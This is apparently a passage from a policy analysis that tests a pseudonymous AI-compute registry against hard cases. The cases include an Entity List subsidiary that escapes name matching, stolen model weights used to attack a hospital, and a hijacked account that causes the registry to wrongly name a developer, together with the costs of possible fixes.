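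The next case is a Singapore company wholly owned by a Chinese chip designer on the US Entity List. It trains a small model, with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to help arrange components on a chip. Only rule 5 could apply. The registry has the parent company's registration number, but the Entity List gives only the parent's name and address, so there is no number to match and the subsidiary stays anonymous. A regulator enforcing export controls would consider this a serious failure.

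To fix this, registry staff could compare addresses and directors whenever the names look similar. In the earlier example of 300 customers, name-matching software produced 15 false matches a year. If the staff correctly dismissed 14 of them, one company a year would still be wrongly named, and the registry would have to pay the staff. The fix would also expose every harmless subsidiary of a listed company. The drafter could exempt the smallest ones by adding a minimum of, say, 10²⁵ FLOP, but this subsidiary would then be anonymous again.

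The last customer is a developer whose model weights a thief has copied. The thief uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. If the thief rented chips from a provider in the scheme, the records lead to the thief's pseudonym and the registry releases the thief's name. The developer has reported the theft under its own pseudonym and remains anonymous. The regulator can send the developer questions about what the model can do.

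The result is much worse if the thief also stole the developer's passwords and ran the attack from its account. The provider's records then lead to the developer, and under rule 6 the registry releases the developer's name immediately. The reviewer discovers the break-in two days later, too late to prevent the release. If the registry waited for the reviewer, a developer that was responsible would have up to three days to delete evidence, and it would claim that somebody had hacked its account.

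The provider could prevent this by freezing the account and saving its logs while the reviewer investigates. An innocent developer would lose up to three days of work. If it rented 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, three days would cost $1.44 million, and whoever runs the scheme could reimburse the developer.
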